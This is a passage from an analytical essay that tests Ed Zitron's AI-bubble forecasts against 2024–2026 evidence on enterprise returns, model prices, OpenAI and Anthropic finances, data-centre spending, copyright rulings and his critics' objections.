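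The other 95% include many organisations that had never tried such tools. About 60% had looked into them and 20% had run a pilot, so roughly a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General tools such as ChatGPT did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies also used their own AI accounts for work, which company figures would not capture. A one-in-four success rate for pilots is still poor, but it comes from a small, non-random sample, and "95% zero return" is a misleading description of it.

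McKinsey's yearly survey of companies is better evidence for Zitron. *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, reported that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though use had kept spreading. In the 2025 edition, most companies that reported an effect put it at less than 5% of operating profit.

Profit may understate the value of AI in business. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and an employee who finishes a report early may use the extra time to rest. But Zitron's argument was about what companies would gain and therefore keep paying for. He predicted "a few digits of profit growth" at best, and most companies in McKinsey's surveys have reported less than that.

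## Costs, lawsuits and the predicted crash

Businesses that buy AI have mostly reported small gains. Zitron thought the companies selling it were in much worse trouble, because they lost money on their products and couldn't make them cheaper. In July 2024 he wrote in *Pop Culture* that generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient" and that he saw no way for costs to fall meaningfully.

### The price of an answer

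The price of getting a given level of performance from a model has since fallen steeply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall in a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

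The price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Estimates also depend on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about 3-fold, on a mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold. Even a 3-fold yearly fall would cut a price by about 90% in two years, so Zitron was wrong about this by any of these estimates.

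A company can also cut prices by accepting bigger losses. Nils Lehr, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that the price curve would be much flatter if it included those losses. But OpenAI spends roughly two dollars for each dollar it earns, so charging customers the full cost would about double its prices. A one-time doubling is small compared with a 13-fold fall every year, though OpenAI may subsidise some models much more than others.

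Zitron gave a different reply in *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic*, an interview with Newcomer (2026). AI companies bill by the token, a word or part of a word, and Zitron said newer models use so many more tokens that customers pay more even when each token is cheaper. Reasoning models do use more tokens because they write out their steps, but Roodman and Bye measured the cost per question, which includes all the tokens. Zitron's point applies to customers who keep moving to the newest model and giving it longer jobs, since their bills can rise while the price of the tasks they ran last year falls.

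### Why OpenAI still loses money

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore spent $20.9 billion, or about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. That is only a little better than the $2.35 Zitron gave in *Godot Isn't Making it*, from late 2024, and in the second quarter of 2026 the figure was worse, at about $2.50. The loss has also grown much larger. Zitron expected OpenAI to lose a little over $5 billion in all of 2024, about half of its loss in the third quarter of 2026.

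The 2026 figure of $2.09 is probably the fairer comparison with Zitron's $2.35, because both appear to leave out staff pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of this pay. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to $2.35, the same as Zitron's. But Zitron's figure fits the $3.7 billion of revenue and $5 billion loss that the *New York Times* reported in September 2024, and that loss also left out pay in shares.

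A company's total spending can rise while the cost of each task falls, if its models do enough extra work. For example, if the cost of a task falls 13-fold and customers ask for 26 times as much, the bill doubles. The company also has to pay for developing its next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on computing power at about 3-fold a year for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic.

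Kelsey Piper, who wrote the 2026 critique of Zitron in The Argument, says Epoch AI also found that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5 but replaced it before recovering the cost of developing it. That contradicts Zitron's statement in *Godot Isn't Making it* that ChatGPT's users were "losing the company money with every prompt", at least for this later model, but it doesn't make OpenAI a sound business. Piper says Zitron refuses to separate training costs from running costs at all. Zitron has a point if OpenAI can never stop training, because developing new models is then a normal cost of staying in business.

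Zitron also argues that subscriptions hide the real price of using AI. He told Newcomer that subscribers can use between $8 and $13.50 worth of tokens for each dollar they pay, and that Uber had spent its yearly token budget in four months. He expects customers to balk when they have to pay by the token. But he values tokens at list prices, which may be well above what they cost to produce, and his figures are for the heaviest users. Piper compares these users to the hungriest diners at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which loses money on them but not on most customers.

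Anthropic is the strongest evidence against Zitron here. In the third quarter of 2026, after that interview, its revenue grew by about 47% to $16.96 billion, and its operating loss was $567 million. It spent about $1.03 for each dollar of revenue, although Zitron had said in April 2024 that AI companies became less profitable with each new model. He told Newcomer that an earlier reported profit at Anthropic reflected a discount on computing power from Elon Musk's SpaceX in May and June 2026, which was before the third quarter began. Anthropic's ratio of spending to revenue looks somewhat better than it would under OpenAI's accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

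### The three-quarter deadline

Zitron's three-quarter deadline passed in December 2024 without a crash. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, he noted that American share prices had reached record highs that year and that Nvidia's shares had risen more than 179% in twelve months. Nvidia's shares rose by about 50% between the essay and the end of the year. To look like the end of a bubble, they would have had to fall to about half their March value.

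The forecast was wrong whether the industry had to prove itself by making a profit or by finding customers. OpenAI and Anthropic made no profit, but no crash followed. The industry had a good claim to have found customers, and the essay's doubts that it would were wrong.

He had also predicted a collapse in the revenues of the biggest technology companies. In a talk in November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with the companies' revenues, by calendar year:

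| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $307bn | $350bn | $403bn | $230bn, up 23% |
| Meta | $135bn | $165bn | $201bn | $117bn, up 30% |
| Microsoft | $228bn | $262bn | $305bn | $173bn, up 18% |

Most of this money comes from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services, so the growth doesn't prove that AI is profitable. Meta also shows signs of strain, as its operating profit rose only 10% in the first half of 2026 while revenue rose 30%, but none of the three companies was dying.

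The data centres were also nearly full. The property firm CBRE put vacant space in North America's main data-centre markets at 1.9% at the end of 2024, then a record low. Low vacancy is imperfect evidence of use, because a tenant can rent space and leave the machines idle. Still, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips it couldn't plug in for lack of powered buildings, which is the opposite of the glut Zitron expected. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

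Zitron feared something worse than the layoffs of 2023, but gave no year for it. Technology companies cut about 264,000 jobs in 2023, 153,000 in 2024 and just over 120,000 in 2025, according to Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks them. Large cuts have continued. Amazon announced about 30,000 between October 2025 and January 2026, but its sales were growing at the time, so an AI crash did not cause them.

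The closest thing to a crash came in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable new model, and investors worried that AI might need fewer chips. That fear was very different from Zitron's, and the shares recovered within months.

### Spending and debt since the deadline

Zitron put the industry's capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, at more than $200 billion for 2024. In February 2026 Amazon said that it alone would spend about that much that year. Zitron's warning of a bubble is more serious now than when he gave it, because much more money depends on future demand.

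A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. An owner short of customers would therefore do better to cut prices than to switch the machines off. If the industry has built too much, this will probably make computing very cheap and cause heavy losses for lenders and shareholders, but leave few of the "acres" of unused buildings described in Zitron's essay.

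In *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026), Zitron argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He points to reports that banks feared they would "choke" on data-centre debt, and reads an $85 billion share sale by Google as a sign that borrowing has become harder. He may be right, but companies also tend to sell shares when the price is high.

Zitron miscalculated the cost of planned data centres. He multiplied their 190 gigawatts of capacity by $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, a cost he took from Nvidia's chief executive, and got $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct result is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the same plans would come to about $7.2 trillion, and developers may never build many of the data centres.

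Zitron counts $375 billion of commitments by Anthropic to buy computing power and chips, and says the company must reach its own projection of $174 billion in yearly revenue by 2029 to pay for them. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise to about two and a half times that level in three years. Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far, but its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% during 2026.

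OpenAI's position looks weaker. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) puts its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and roughly the same at the end of November. It would need about $84 billion a year to cover costs at their third-quarter rate. Two months is a short period to judge by, especially after a quarter in which revenue rose by almost half. OpenAI had also been cutting prices aggressively.

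The company had also told investors in September that the annualised figure was $70 billion. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the lower number as an admission that AI companies' finances were weaker than their leaders claimed. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explains that the higher number had counted sales through partners in full. Investors had good reason to be annoyed, even though the $20 billion gap came from how sales were counted and not from business lost in a month.

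Investors have nevertheless kept funding AI companies. In August 2025, Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* (2025) listed events he thought could burst the bubble over the next 18 months. He expected funding to dry up and OpenAI or Anthropic to collapse, and called it "nigh-on impossible" for either to go public. OpenAI announced a $122 billion fundraising in March 2026. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price that day, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The 18 months end in February 2027, so little time remains for his other predictions to come true.

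### The copyright forecast

Zitron predicted a copyright defeat that would hurt every industry using the models, and he thought only the largest AI companies could afford the retraining and licences that might follow.

American courts have so far ruled more favorably for AI developers than Zitron expected. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, so they did not need the authors' permission. But Judge William Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, and he said that copying books for training will often be illegal.

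Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement was very large for a copyright case but came to less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter.

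The clearest American defeat for a developer is that of ROSS Intelligence, which trained a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, on Westlaw's case summaries. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use. However, the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, and the ruling did not disrupt an active business because ROSS had stopped operating years earlier.

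OpenAI lost a case in Munich in November 2025, when a court ruled that its models had unlawfully memorised and reproduced German song lyrics. Read literally, Zitron's prediction that one of these companies would lose was correct, but he has so far been wrong about the consequences, since none of these cases has forced a developer to retrain its models.

A lawsuit could still hurt AI developers. The Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were pending in November 2026. The *New York Times*, one of the publishers, asked in its original complaint for the destruction of models trained on its articles. Developers replace their models every few months, so under such an order, losing the training data would probably hurt them more than losing the models.

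### Early or wrong

Piper argues that Zitron changed his case when the facts no longer supported it. In 2024 he quoted companies that admitted to earning little from AI. By 2026, with revenue in the billions, he suggested that the revenue might be false. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud, and wrote that he would "bet" OpenAI counted free tokens as sales, though he admitted he had no proof. He also questioned how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million to more than $2.3 billion in about four months.

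Anthropic's filing to go public has since answered much of that. It reported the equivalent of more than $5.6 billion a month in revenue, and its directors face legal liability if the numbers are false. OpenAI is still private, and an outsider might distrust its announcements because its $70 billion figure counts partners' sales in full, though that is very different from inventing sales.

Piper's account is slightly oversimplified, because Zitron never dropped the economic argument. *AI Is Slowing Down*, published after her article, is mostly about the question she wanted him to address, whether revenue can ever cover the cost of the data centres. She agrees with part of his argument. She thinks programming alone is probably too small a market to justify the planned construction if AI stops improving, and that competition could bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Her better objection is that Zitron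 says companies are building too much and also failing to build what they announced, when the glut will be smaller if many of the data centres never open.

Luu objects mainly to Zitron's confidence. Zitron called one OpenAI forecast so egregious that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime, and OpenAI has met it so far. Luu mentions the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast made with 99% confidence adds a penalty of 0.0001 if it comes true and 0.98 if it fails, so a few failures badly hurt a forecaster's score. Zitron gave no percentages, so Luu had to infer them from the insults he used.

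Luu's sample also has limits. ChatGPT supplied a list of predictions, and Luu removed those that could not be shown to be false, which excluded open-ended forecasts of a crash that could still come true. Luu is fair to Zitron on at least one prediction that a Reddit user had scored as wrong. The user took Zitron to have said that OpenAI would collapse within two years, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise much more money. Luu thought this too obvious to earn credit.

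Luu also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that a spreadsheet behind Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue skipped some dates and counted others twice. Zitron had used the low total to suggest that something was wrong with Anthropic's figures. One critic in Luu's piece thinks such errors are deliberate. Carelessness seems more likely, because the mistake in Zitron's data-centre calculation made his case look weaker.

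Zitron answered the charge that "being early is the same thing as being wrong" in *Bursting Bubbles* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He sees the charge as a way to silence anyone who questions a boom, and objects that AI's supporters never say who will win, or when. "The bubble is yet to burst," he writes, but it is "very much on the way". He also complains, fairly, that the big cloud companies don't report clearly how much they earn from AI.

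In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he argues that a crash would now hurt far more people. Nine companies tied to AI make up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, and shares account for 37.9% of American household wealth. These figures indicate how bad a crash could be, but not how likely it is.

An early warning can still prove useful. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, more than three years before technology shares peaked. By October 2002 the Nasdaq Composite index had fallen below its level on the day he spoke, so an investor who sold immediately and stayed out had lost nothing by doing so. Share prices have not fallen back in this way since Zitron's warning. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were together worth about $7 trillion when he published his essay and $13.5 trillion in October 2026,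 so they would have to lose almost half their value to return to their earlier level. Unlike Greenspan, Zitron also gave his first warning a deadline, and the crash did not come by then.
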